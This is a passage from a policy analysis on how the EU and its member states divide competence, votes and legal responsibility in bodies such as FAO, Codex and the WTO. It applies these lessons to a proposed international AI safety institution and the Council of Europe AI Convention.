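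Even there, governments are not entirely free to act alone. Both the EU and its member states are parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Sweden proposed adding a group of chemicals known as PFOS to the treaty, although EU governments had agreed on a common strategy that did not include them. As Geerardyn recounts, the Court found in 2010 that Sweden had breached its duty of cooperation by acting alone. Neither Sweden's right as a party to make proposals nor its earlier consultation with the other governments excused this.

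### The attempt to change the lists

In May 2013 the Commission asked the governments to replace both the 1994 declaration and the 1991 arrangement. It wrote in *The role of the European Union in the Food and Agriculture Organisation* (2013) that the arrangement had "constantly led to time-consuming discussions on the division of competences", which left the working party too little time for the substance of EU positions. It also thought both texts were out of date, because the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, had made the Commission the EU's representative abroad except in foreign and security policy, which FAO does not deal with.

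Under the Commission's plan, the EU would give FAO a general declaration and an extra note about a particular meeting "when required". If the EU already had a position on a subject, for instance because it had legislated on it, the Commission would write the speaking notes and send them to the Council for information. The governments would have to agree a position only where the EU had none. The EU would present all its positions from behind its own nameplate.

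The Commission stood to gain from this, since governments would have contradicted it less. But other evidence also suggests that arguments over competence are slow. Geerardyn cites an account in which officials took four days and nights to negotiate the declaration for a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks. FAO work has not become much easier, even on fisheries, where the EU's powers are clearest. In January 2026 the Council presidency had to put forward a compromise on the list for an FAO fisheries sub-committee, according to the Council of the European Union's *Second session of the FAO-COFI Sub-Committee on Fisheries Management* (2026).

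Most governments disliked the plan from the start. By April 2015, 20 of the then 28 had submitted a joint paper with drafting suggestions, which Austria supported. By then, a very large majority wanted to keep deciding who had competence and who would vote on each item. They also wanted the Council to keep agreeing the positions, including at meetings in Rome if negotiations progressed. The Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had "fundamental reservations" and took no active part in the drafting.

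Part of the dispute was whether FAO's Rule XLII required a list covering every agenda item, as the governments said and the Commission denied. The governments have the better reading on voting, because the rule refers to "each particular agenda item". On competence, it refers only to "any specific question", so the Commission's reading is arguable there. The Commission could have proposed a list that named the voter for each item and left out competence. That would have removed the most abstract part of the dispute, though perhaps not the most bitter, since the right to vote and the right to speak usually go together.

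The Commission and the governments came closer on the general declaration. The Commission's draft copied the list of the EU's exclusive powers from the treaties, including monetary policy for the euro. The governments' version named only the two that matter to FAO's work, trade and the conservation of marine life. The working party endorsed that version in September 2014, and the Commission accepted it on condition that this did not prejudge the talks on the internal arrangement.

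Those talks then stalled. Coreper discussed them in May 2015 but took no decision (Council of the European Union, 2015). The Commission promised new wording, and many governments wanted the working party to look at it first. The governments do not appear to have adopted either text since. If they have not, FAO's general account of the EU's powers is still the one from 1994, 15 years before the Lisbon Treaty.

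Officials have continued to draw up a list for each meeting in the old form. For the 2025 Conference, they treated the list as a separate task from agreeing the EU's position and were still working on both 16 days before the opening, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025). The Council's *37th Session of the Committee on Fisheries (COFI)* (2026) shows that in July 2026 they were preparing a list for a September meeting.

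### What other countries get from the lists

The lists are useful to the other members of FAO. Suppose that, at the 2024 meeting on commodities, Brazil had wanted to change a conclusion about fertiliser markets and win support for an International Coffee Day, which was on the same agenda. From the list, Brazil could have learned to approach the Commission about fertiliser and the national governments about coffee. Without it, Brazil might have lobbied the wrong people, and might also have worried that Europe could vote twice.

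According to Geerardyn, other countries want to know in advance who will vote, who will carry out the meeting's decisions, and who will answer for a breach. FAO's lists make clear who will vote but give little information on the other two questions, because the label "shared" does not show which side would have to change its laws.

General declarations do worse on all three. They are usually vague, and the EU rarely updates them. Its declaration under the UN's law of the sea convention dates from 1998, and the EU has since amended or merged several of the laws it lists. In 1978 the Court of Justice held that the exact division of powers was a domestic question in which other countries had no need to intervene, but it has since called one declaration "a useful reference base". In 2002 it annulled part of another, on nuclear safety, because the Council had left out powers belonging to Euratom,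 the EU's sister organisation for nuclear energy.

So the Commission wanted to cut back the part of the FAO system that works best for outsiders. Most of the burden falls on officials in Brussels, but some of it reaches the other delegations. When European officials use up their preparation time on competence, they arrive in Rome with positions they have barely discussed and cannot easily change. Geerardyn describes a similar effect in recent negotiations on a treaty for marine life in the high seas. EU governments could speak only from an agreed position, which was often the least that all of them would accept, and they reacted slowly to other countries' proposals.

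### Dividing an AI evaluation

An AI safety body with both the EU and its member states as members could copy FAO's rules, but its agenda items would be harder to label. Suppose one item was the result of a joint test of whether a new general-purpose model helps people break into power grid control systems.

The item would partly concern product safety. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks. Under the ERTA doctrine, probably only the EU could accept an international commitment that changed those duties, such as a requirement that every developer run this test before release.

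It would also concern research, because someone had to design the test and measure its reliability. The EU's treaties treat research differently from most shared subjects. The EU can run its own programmes, but this "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs". France's AI institute could therefore bring its own test results to the meeting even if the Commission also brought some, as long as it did not undercut an agreed EU position.

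Finally, the result would concern national security. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to attack European grids and whether they lack the skills the model provides. The member states would not want the Commission to speak for them on that, just as they do not under the AI Convention.

FAO's method would label the whole item "shared" and give the vote to the EU or its member states, depending on which had authority over the item's main subject. With the fishing agreement, the judges could see from the text that it was mostly about conserving fish. Here, the Commission could reasonably describe the test as a check on a product, and an interior ministry could as reasonably call it a warning about an attack. The main subject might depend on the test result. If the model proved useless to attackers, the discussion would stay on measurement and developers' duties, where the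 EU has the stronger claim. If it proved very useful to them, the discussion would move to security, and the governments would want the vote back just as the body had to decide something important.

Dividing the item would help. The body could take the test method, the developers' duties and the information about attackers separately, much as FAO's Conference does with the reports on fisheries and forestry. That should work for planned business like agreeing a common benchmark. It would work less well for a decision that needs all three kinds of information at once, such as recommending that governments restrict access to the model until its developer has fixed the problem.

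An emergency meeting would also leave little time to prepare the list. For the FAO meeting in June 2026, work on the list began almost three weeks ahead, and drafting and revising it took at least six days. If someone stole a dangerous model and the body called a meeting for the following day, the working party in Brussels would not yet have an agenda to go through. FAO's lists allow for some change, since several entries carry the note "without prejudice to further information", but the officials still need a starting point.

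The founders of an AI body could write a default division of roles between the EU and its member states into its rules, set by type of decision rather than by agenda item. The EU would vote on anything that binds developers, the member states would vote on anything that uses classified information, and each could present its own research. The EU and its members could file a different division before a meeting, but the default would apply if they failed to agree on one.

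FAO presumes that member states keep any powers the bloc has not declared, which would be a poor rule for an AI safety institution. The EU is still adding to its AI legislation and seldom updates its declarations, so the 27 governments would soon hold votes that EU law forbids them to use as they like. The opposite presumption would fit the AI Act better, but it would give the Commission the EU's only vote on matters that member governments do not allow it to discuss.

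## How many votes should a bloc have?

Once the EU and its governments have settled which of them votes on an item, the other members still have to decide how many votes the EU gets. FAO, Codex and the WTO start from the number of EU member states, while other bodies give the EU a single vote or votes in proportion to trade. The choice makes a modest difference in a body with nearly 200 members, but in the AI Convention, which only 20 states besides the EU have signed, it could decide whether the EU can outvote everyone else combined.

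### Counting the member states

FAO gives each country one vote. The *Constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations* (1945), which FAO's members amended in 1991 to admit blocs, gives a bloc as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote in the meeting. The EU therefore normally casts 27 votes, even if some of its states send nobody. A country that owes two years' contributions usually loses its vote in the FAO Conference, so if Greece fell that far behind, the EU would cast 26. In the FAO Council, which has only 49 elected members, the EU has one vote for each of its states that holds a seat.

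The rules of procedure of the Codex Alimentarius Commission use nearly the same words as FAO's but count only member states that are also present when the vote is taken. If seven EU delegations were absent, the EU would have 20 votes in Codex but 27 in FAO. The Codex rule seems fairer to small countries. Suriname loses its vote if its only delegate is out of the room, while under FAO's rule the EU would still cast Malta's vote if Malta's delegate were absent.

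Codex and FAO both keep blocs out of elected posts. In Codex the EU cannot hold office or vote in elections, and in FAO it cannot sit on the Council as an elected member or join certain small committees. The EU loses little from these limits because its member states can do all of these things themselves, so a Danish official, for example, can chair Codex.

The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* gives the EU, under its old name of the European Communities, as many votes as it has member states in the WTO, regardless of how many of them attend.

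### Why the EU and its states do not vote together

If the EU could cast 27 votes and its member states could then cast their own, together they would have 54. FAO and Codex prevent this through alternative voting, under which either the bloc or its member states may vote, but not both. A WTO footnote has the same effect by capping the combined votes of the EU and its member states at the number of those states. Since the EU casts all 27 votes whenever it votes, its member states have none left.

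A bloc that joins on these terms therefore adds no votes to the total, as Sweden pointed out in the 2001 Codex debate. This is a good answer about the number of votes but not about how they are cast, since one official casting 27 votes always casts them the same way.

Some bodies don't require alternation, so a bloc can vote alongside its member states. The EU joined the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, in 2023. A document on the Austrian Parliament's website lists 22 EU states that were parties in April 2026. According to a 2025 EU decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU has one vote in the committee of the parties in addition to theirs, for a total of 23. There are 16 other parties, so the extra vote raises the combined share of the EU and its states only from 58% to 59%, but a new institution would have trouble justifying that vote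 in principle.

### Why the numbers matter less in the WTO

WTO members decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes if no member present formally objects. An objection from Paraguay therefore has the same legal force as one from the EU, even though the EU has 27 votes.

Vote counts matter only if consensus fails. If a WTO member asks to be excused from an obligation under the WTO agreement itself, for example, the others have up to 90 days to reach consensus, after which three quarters of the members can grant the waiver. The EU has 27 of the roughly 42 votes needed to block one. In practice, WTO members have almost never voted. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) described consensus as dominating even though the agreement provides for votes, and asked whether the practice was adequate for making and revising rules. A vote would often be pointless anyway, because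 a majority that outvoted the EU or the US on a tariff question would have a rule that one of the world's largest traders had just rejected.

The WTO's practice of deciding by consensus could change slowly. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, found that every reform submission it reviewed affirmed consensus, but that a growing number also suggested ways to qualify or bypass it. If WTO members did start to vote, the EU's 27 votes would be well protected, because a change to the article that grants them takes effect only when every member accepts it. The founders of an AI body should assume that their first voting rule may be just as hard to change.

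### One vote, or votes by trade

Regional fisheries bodies usually treat the EU as one member with one vote. In the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, which has 13 members, the EU's vote counts the same as Iceland's.

Having only one vote has hurt the EU at least once. In early 1995, members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization narrowly approved a Canadian proposal that cut the European share of the Greenland halibut catch to about 3,400 tonnes. The European Community had one vote, although it spoke for the large Spanish and Portuguese fleets. It then used its right to object to opt out of the measure, and set its own quota more than five times as high. In March, Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler in international waters. The Community could accept having one vote partly because it could opt out, but opting out nearly wrecked the quota system. An AI body that gave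 a large member one vote and a similar right to object would risk a similar breakdown over, say, a limit on dangerous training runs.

Commodity organisations weight votes by trade. Under the 2007 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries share 1,000 votes and importing countries share another 1,000. Each member gets five votes, plus a share of the rest based on how much coffee it exported or imported over the previous four years. The EU is a single importing member, and its states have no votes of their own. If consensus fails, a decision needs 70% of the votes on each side. The EU imports enough coffee to block a decision alone, though the agreement caps each member at just under two thirds of its side's votes.

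The two-sided count is the more useful part for AI. A body could count votes separately for the countries where companies build the most capable models and the countries that mainly use them, so that neither group could impose rules on the other. The EU would probably be one of the largest members of the user group, though France might object to being classed as a user.

### Twenty-seven votes out of 47

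The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties to the AI Convention. If all 21 signatories became parties, the EU would have 27 of the 47 votes and the 20 states would have one each. With everyone voting, a simple majority would be 24, so the EU could pass anything alone, even if all 20 states, including the US, Japan and the UK, voted against it. Under a two-thirds rule it would need 32 votes, and it could get the extra five from Albania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine, all of which want to join the EU. It could also block anything, because the 20 states would be 12 votes short without it.

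With one vote, the EU would need 10 allies for a simple majority of 11 votes and 13 for a two-thirds majority of 14.

The table compares the EU's share of the votes in each body, assuming that every member votes. The WTO has 166 members, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work?*. One of them is the EU, which votes only in place of its states, so there are 165 votes.

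| Body | EU's votes | All votes | EU's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | 27 | 194 | 14% |
| Codex | 27 | 188 | 14% |
| WTO | 27 | 165 | 16% |
| Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization | 1 | 13 | 8% |
| AI Convention, first five parties, 27 votes | 27 | 31 | 87% |
| AI Convention, all 21 signatories, 27 votes | 27 | 47 | 57% |
| AI Convention, all 21 signatories, one vote | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| AI Convention, everyone who may sign it, 27 votes | 27 | 57 | 47% |

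The EU's 27 votes are a seventh of the total in FAO but more than half in the AI Convention, because so few other states have signed the Convention. A bloc with 27 votes loses its automatic majority once there are 27 other members, and can no longer block a two-thirds vote on its own once there are 54. FAO, Codex and the WTO are far past both thresholds. The AI Convention would pass the first if all 30 other eligible states joined, but could reach the second only by admitting countries that did not help to draft it.

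The problem would be worse in small testing bodies. If the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began to vote, and the EU cast 27 votes, including France's, it would have 27 of the 35 votes. If each member had one vote instead, the EU and France would have two of ten, and France would in effect be counted twice.

### The usual formulas would not give the EU 27

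FAO and the WTO give the EU one vote for each of its member states that also belongs to the organization. No EU state is a party to the AI Convention, so copying either rule word for word would give the EU no votes there.

Treaties closer to the AI Convention have the same difficulty. In the committee for the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, a regional organisation has as many votes as it has member states that are parties, according to the rules reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. Knowledge Ecology International (2024), a group that works on intellectual property, points to a similar rule in a 2013 treaty on access to books for blind people. The EU joined that treaty, but none of its member states has ratified it in its own name, so the rule, read literally, gives the EU no votes.

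According to the Council of the European Union, the EU itself proposed such a formula in 2024 for the Istanbul Convention committee. Its votes would equal the number of its member states that were parties to the convention and bound by EU action on the subject. The EU added that this did not prejudge its position on other Council of Europe treaties.

The purpose of these formulas supports the EU's case better than their wording does. They leave out EU states that have not joined because, under a mixed agreement, such a state might not be bound by everything in the treaty. When the EU joins alone, the treaty binds all 27 states through EU law. The EU can fairly argue that it brings 27 countries into the Convention and that the count should reflect them, although none of these bodies has explicitly granted this.

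### Every party can refuse

The Conference has to adopt its voting rules by consensus, so any party can block a rule that gives the EU 27 votes, and the EU can block one that gives it a single vote. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), consensus here means that there is no formal vote and nobody maintains an objection. A government that objects but then gives way therefore does not block the rules.

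A government opposed to giving the EU 27 votes could quote the same document, which describes the Conference as ensuring "equal participation of all Parties in the decision-making process". That sentence alone would not settle the dispute, because the EU could reply that every party will be free to attend, speak and make proposals however many votes it has.

The number of votes the EU gets may depend more on who ratifies early than on the arguments, because only existing parties take part in the consensus. If four small European states ratified first, they would settle the matter with the EU, whose market they depend on, and a state such as Japan that joined later would have to accept the result. Any government that cares about this number therefore has a reason to ratify early, which could be a useful side effect.

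The Istanbul Convention suggests a possible compromise. In 2024 the committee's secretariat proposed that some sensitive decisions require both two thirds of all votes cast and more than half of the votes cast by parties other than the EU and its states. According to the Council of the European Union, the EU would accept the second condition only when it and its states were voting with at least two thirds of all the votes in the committee. They had about 58%, so the condition would not have applied. The chair's February 2025 compromise essentially kept the old rule of one extra EU vote. According to EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation, it also wrote the committee's habit of consensus into the rules and promised a review within three years.

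The secretariat's version would suit the AI Convention quite well. If all 21 signatories joined, the EU could keep its 27 votes but would also need 11 of the other 20 parties, so it could no longer pass anything by itself. The EU's version would protect the other parties only while there were 13 or fewer, because a fourteenth would take the EU below two thirds of the votes. The updated data protection convention already has a stronger rule than either version. Deciding that a party is not complying takes four fifths of the votes, including a majority of the states outside any bloc that has joined.

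A double majority does not remove the EU's power to block decisions. To do that under a two-thirds rule, the other parties would have to limit the EU to 10 of 30 votes. They may not think this is worth a fight, because the Conference's recommendations on interpreting the Convention are not binding, although the parties should take them into account in good faith. Amendments, and invitations to states that did not help draft the treaty, need every party's acceptance however votes are allocated.

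The parties should not copy the Codex rules on elections or quorum, however. Under the election rules, a bloc cannot hold office but its member states can. The member states are not parties to the AI Convention, so under the same rules nobody from the EU's 27 countries could chair the Conference. For quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, Codex counts a bloc as one member for each of its states present. In a Conference of 47 votes, the EU could then form a quorum by itself.

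### What should a vote measure?

Supporters of "one state, one vote" disagree about how it applies to blocs. The EU's view is that France and Estonia are sovereign states that would each have a vote if they joined separately, and they should not lose it because they act together. The other view is that the EU is one actor on this subject, like the United States, which does not get 50 votes. The EU's position is somewhat awkward because it cited its exclusive power in this area to explain why its member states could not join the AI Convention, yet it wants a vote for each of them.

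Even so, the practical case for counting states is strong. Giving a bloc one vote penalises countries for pooling their powers, even though that pooling makes the EU useful as a partner. The rule would also probably fail to limit the EU to one vote, because the EU could authorise its member states to join. They would then have 27 votes between them and would normally coordinate how they cast them.

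Allocating votes by population would give the EU a smaller share. It has about 450 million people, roughly two fifths of the 21 signatories' total, which would equal 19 of 47 votes. In a worldwide body it would have 5% to 6% of the votes, while China and India together would have more than a third. Population is a reasonable basis for deciding whose interests count, but few governments would accept it, and Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, would have almost no say.

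The EU produces about a third of the signatories' total economic output and roughly a sixth of the world's. The second figure is close to its share of WTO votes. Market size is relevant because companies that want to sell to Europeans already have to follow EU rules. But that gives the EU influence before any meeting starts, and extra votes would reward it again for its market size.

Allocating votes by computing capacity would favour the countries that host the largest data centres. By most estimates the US has well over half of the world's AI computing power and the EU well under a tenth. There is some reason to use this measure, since an inspection body would need the host countries' cooperation. But it is a bad basis for votes, because governments could gain them by building data centres faster. The body would also have to decide whether an American company's chips in Norway counted for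 Norway or the US.

Allocating votes by the number of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, has similar faults. The US and China have nearly all of them, and the EU's best candidate is Mistral, in Paris. Members would argue about which companies qualified, and the most votes would go to the governments under the most pressure from developers to keep the rules light. But if developers didn't count towards votes, a majority of countries without any could adopt rules that the US and China then ignored.

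The IAEA handles this better by reserving seats on its governing board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, while still giving every board member one vote. An AI agency could do the same for countries with frontier developers. It would have to drop the FAO's ban on electing blocs, or France would sit on the board while the European Commission, which supervises Mistral's general-purpose models, was kept out.

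Of these measures, counting states gives the EU its largest share of votes in the AI Convention, so the other parties have reason to be suspicious of that method there. In a body open to the whole world, counting states gives the EU a share close to its economic weight, and the number of states is much harder to manipulate than the number of chips.

### What happens to dissenting members

When the EU votes as a bloc, disagreement among its members disappears from the count. Suppose the 47-vote Conference considers a recommendation that EU governments support by 16 to 11 and the other 20 parties oppose by 14 to 6. If the 27 voted separately, the recommendation would fail by 25 to 22. If the EU cast all 27 votes in favour, it would pass by 33 to 14, which is more than two thirds.

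Debate can also narrow. The Codex rules let member states "develop or support" the bloc's position on matters within its competence, but do not mention opposing it. On agenda items that involve both EU and national powers, Codex meetings, like FAO's, consider only the side that has the vote when making decisions. A footnote to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's amendment admitting blocs makes clear that this also applies to decisions made by consensus.

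The EU's defenders can answer that the 11 governments already had a chance to persuade the others in Brussels. If the subject falls within the EU's powers, those governments also have to carry out the result, so other countries would learn little about what they will do from a separate vote against it. National delegations also hide disagreement. A British minister does not report how the cabinet divided, and nobody expects Scotland to vote separately.

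This seems right about votes, as long as the body is large enough that 27 of them do not decide the outcome, but it is less convincing about evidence. If the Dutch authorities had found a way around a model's safeguards and the EU had agreed to call the model acceptable, the other members would still need the finding, even if the Netherlands had accepted the EU position. A footnote to the Codex amendment allows a meeting's report to include the views of the side without the vote, if it labels them as such. An AI safety body should go further and let any national authority put its test results on the record before the bloc votes, even if they contradict the bloc's position.

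## Who answers for a broken commitment?

Regardless of how an AI body counts the EU's votes, its other members will want to know whom to hold accountable when Europe breaks a commitment. The WTO has the longest record on this. Since 1995 its panels have judged many complaints about European trade measures, including some taken only by national officials. The losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body until 2019, when it stopped work because the US had blocked new appointments.

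### Why the EU and its states both joined the WTO

The Commission wanted the European Community to join the WTO alone, and in 1994 it asked the Court of Justice whether that was possible. In Opinion 1/94, the Court ruled that the Community alone had power over trade in goods. On services, it had exclusive power only where neither the supplier nor the customer travelled, as when an American bank advised a French client by phone. If the bank opened a branch in Paris, the member states had a say. On intellectual property, the Community's exclusive power covered little more than stopping counterfeit goods at the border. The Community and its member states therefore had to join together.

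The Commission had warned that joint membership would lead to endless arguments over competence. The Court of Justice held that such practical problems could not change who had competence, and it required the Community and its member states to cooperate closely in negotiating, concluding and carrying out the agreement. They would need to cooperate on retaliation because a WTO member that wins a case may get permission to retaliate in a different area of trade. If Spain had won a dispute about services and wanted to respond with a tariff on the loser's wine, it would have needed the Community to impose it.

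The Lisbon Treaty removed most of this division in 2009 by bringing services, the commercial side of intellectual property and foreign direct investment into the EU's exclusive trade power. The EU Court of Justice's *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017) found that the EU alone could conclude nearly all of a modern trade agreement. The exceptions included investments that give the investor no control over a company. If governments founded the WTO today, the EU could probably join without its member states. But the member states never left, so a country with a complaint can still file it against one of them.

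### Disputes over what national officials did

In the 1990s, the US brought a WTO complaint against the EU, Ireland and the UK over tariffs on American equipment for linking office computers into local networks. Exporters had expected to pay the EU's low tariff on computers, but Irish and British customs offices classified some of the equipment as telecommunications gear, which carried a higher tariff. The EU ran the defence and told the panel that it would take full responsibility for tariff measures, whether Brussels or a national office had taken them. The panel ruled against the EU and made no separate finding of breach against the two states. Only the EU appealed, according to the WTO Appellate Body's report, *European Communities* (1998). The Appellate Body pointed out that the export market was the whole EU, since goods move freely within it, but it overturned the panel's main finding,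 so neither the EU nor the two states had to change anything.

The complaint still had some effect. By June 1996 the Commission was considering EU-wide classification of computer equipment to avoid similar disputes, according to European Sources Online.

In 2004 the US brought a WTO complaint about the EU's customs system, this time against the EU alone. WTO members must administer their customs laws uniformly, but the EU leaves national offices to apply its single customs code. Hoekman and Mavroidis, in *Nothing dramatic regarding administration of customs laws*, describe one of the US's examples, in which German officials classified the lining used in blackout curtains differently from officials in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and the UK. The panel found a breach, and the EU appealed. In November 2006 the Appellate Body overturned the finding on curtain lining but upheld a similar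 one on flat-screen monitors, which some offices treated as computer equipment and others as video equipment. It did not require the EU to set up a central customs agency, but the EU had to answer for the inconsistencies among its national offices.

The EU had already described its system in much the same way. In a 2005 case about protected food names, it told a panel that national authorities carrying out EU law "act de facto as organs of the Community", and the panel accepted this.

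In a WTO case about genetically modified crops, the EU had to defend national bans that the Commission was trying to end. The US, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 about the EU's delays in approving these crops, and about nine bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed on products the EU had already approved. The complaints named only the EU, which never disputed that the national bans counted as its own measures. The Commission thought the bans lacked scientific support, but in June 2005, with the case still pending, national ministers voted down its proposals to lift them. In September 2006 the panel found that all nine bans broke WTO rules because none was based on a proper risk assessment.

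The EU then had to bring the bans into line, but the Commission needed the ministers' cooperation. As a result, the complainants could not get all the bans lifted, even though they had won against the right defendant. In 2009 the ministers voted to let Austria keep its bans on growing two kinds of modified maize. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, and in 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could restrict cultivation for reasons other than safety.

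### The Airbus case

In the Airbus dispute, by contrast, the US requested consultations over subsidies with the EU, France, Germany, Spain and the UK in October 2004, according to the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017), the printed edition of a 2010 ruling. The most important subsidies were loans the four governments had made to help Airbus develop new aircraft, which it would repay from sales.

The Commission presented one defence and asked the panel to remove the four states from the case. The panel refused because each state was a WTO member in its own right and had to answer claims against it. It considered any responsibility the EU took on to be an internal European matter. The panel recommended that "the Member granting each subsidy" withdraw it or remove its harmful effects. According to the American Society of International Law, that obligation fell on the EU after the 2011 appeal.

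Only the governments could change their loans, however. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the US to impose countermeasures worth about $7.5 billion a year. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the Special DSB Meeting* (2019) records the EU's "serious concerns" about the award. The US put a 25% tariff on many European foods, including Parmesan from Italy, which was not one of the four lenders. France and Spain changed the terms of their A350 loans in July 2020, and the US suspended the tariffs in 2021.

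French and Spanish loans therefore cost Italian cheesemakers money. They had little chance of recovering it from the EU, because in 2008 the Court of Justice had rejected a similar claim by an Italian battery maker that lost sales because of American tariffs in a dispute about bananas.

The table also includes a 2010 case about tariffs on electronics such as flat screens. The case title in the WTO's *Tariff Treatment of Certain Information Technology Products* (2010) names the "European Communities and its member States". But the panel asked only the EU to change its measures, according to *Tariff Treatment and IT Products*, a note from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

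| Dispute and year of final ruling | Complaint against | Held responsible | Who had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment, 1998 | EU, Ireland, UK | EU, until the appeal overturned the finding | Nobody |
| Customs administration, 2006 | EU | EU | EU, to make national offices agree |
| Modified crops, 2006 | EU | EU | EU, and the governments with bans |
| Electronics tariffs, 2010 | EU and its member states | EU | EU |
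| Airbus, 2011 | EU, France, Germany, Spain, UK | EU, for subsidies that included the four states' loans | EU, and the governments that made the loans |

The Commission led the defence in all five disputes, so complainants had one opponent whose answers they could rely on, though it could not always fix the problem. The EU could correct a tariff by itself. It had much more difficulty with the crop bans and the Airbus loans, where national governments had made the decisions and wanted to keep them.

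### Responsibility outside the WTO

These results depended partly on the EU's willingness to accept responsibility. General international law is less certain. The main text is the *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but the General Assembly took note of them in December 2011, and lawyers use them as a starting point.

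Under the articles, an organisation is responsible if conduct attributed to it breaches one of its obligations. This covers the conduct of its staff, and also that of a state's officials if the state has placed them at the organisation's disposal and the organisation has effective control over what they do, or if the organisation adopts the conduct as its own. An Irish customs officer applying the EU tariff fits these rules badly, because Ireland employs and supervises the officer and the EU doesn't direct each decision. Unless the EU accepted the decision as its own, as it did in the computer equipment case, a lawyer relying only on these rules might well attribute it to Ireland.

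The Commission had asked for a special rule attributing such decisions to the EU. The experts did not write one, but Article 64 allows special rules, including those within an organisation. So the WTO rulings may show that a special rule exists for the EU, or only that the EU chose not to argue.

Other courts have ruled the opposite way. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland was answerable for seizing an aircraft that a Turkish company had leased from Yugoslavia's airline, although an EU regulation on sanctions had left Ireland no choice. Ireland won the case on other grounds. Ireland was a party to the human rights convention and the EU was not, so if Ireland had escaped responsibility, nobody would have had to answer the complaint.

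Under the articles, a member state answers for its organisation's breach only if it has accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility. If an organisation and a state are both responsible for the same breach, the injured party can pursue either, but cannot recover its losses twice. An organisation cannot use its internal rules to excuse a breach, so the EU could not defend itself by arguing that EU law leaves a task to national authorities.

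The Court of Justice has suggested that joint liability is the default for mixed agreements. In a 1994 case about aid to African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, it held that the Community and its member states were jointly liable for every obligation in their agreement, except where the agreement said otherwise. A declaration of competence can be one way to make such an exception.

A 2015 opinion is closer to the AI Convention because it deals with agreements that the EU makes alone. Seven West African states had asked ITLOS, the tribunal for the UN's law of the sea convention, who was liable when foreign vessels fished illegally in their waters. One question concerned vessels operating under an agreement with an international organisation. The judges answered unanimously that this question applied only to organisations whose members had transferred their power over fishing, and that the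 EU was the only such organisation. If the EU alone signs a fishing agreement, the duties of the country where a vessel is registered become the EU's. Under such an agreement, Senegal could therefore hold the EU, but not Spain, liable for failing to control a Spanish trawler.

The EU has a duty of due diligence, which means it must have suitable rules and make a serious effort to enforce them, but it would not be liable for every illegal catch. The tribunal also considered what happens if the EU and its member states blame each other. A coastal state can ask them who is responsible for a particular matter, and if they fail to answer within a reasonable time or contradict each other, they are jointly liable. The opinion is not binding, but this part of it is based on a rule that has been in the law of the sea convention since 1982.

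### Joint emission targets

The climate treaties take another approach and give each member state a share of the bloc's promise. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 15 countries then in the EU promised to cut their combined emissions to 8% below the 1990 level over the years 2008 to 2012. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21%, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%. If the group met its total, nobody was in breach, even if Portugal had emitted more than its share. If the group missed the total, each state would answer for its own share, individually and together with the Community. The group comfortably beat its target, so the second rule never applied.

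The Paris Agreement removed the rule that protected member states from responsibility for missing their own targets if the group met its combined total. When the EU and its member states act jointly, each state is still responsible, individually and together with the EU, for the emission level the group assigned to it. The consequences of missing that level are mild because the agreement obliges countries to pursue measures aimed at their targets but not to reach them, and its compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

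The founders of an AI safety institution could use the Paris rule for anything they can count, such as the number of evaluators each country provides. The rule would work less well for safety. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in Germany makes up for a tonne emitted in Portugal, but careful inspection in Germany does nothing about a dangerous system that Portugal has failed to inspect.

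### Who enforces the AI Act

The EU has committed to carrying out the AI Convention through the AI Act and other EU laws, so whether it keeps that commitment depends on the bodies that enforce those laws. Article 88 of the act already gave the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, puts the AI Office in charge of more of the systems that companies build on those models.

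| What needs supervision | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | National authorities |
| AI that protects critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies | National authorities |
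| AI that police forces, border agencies or banks provide themselves | National authorities |
| AI for the administration of justice | National authorities |
| Other systems built on another company's model | National authorities |
| Organisations using a system that an unrelated company built | National authorities |
| AI used by the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

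The AI Office has had enforcement powers over models since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have the model withdrawn from the European market. The office prefers to talk to developers first. For the systems it supervises, its officials can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff. If someone obstructs them, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary.

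If another country complained about a general-purpose model, the EU would be in much the same position as it is with a tariff complaint, because the institution answering the complaint could also correct the problem.

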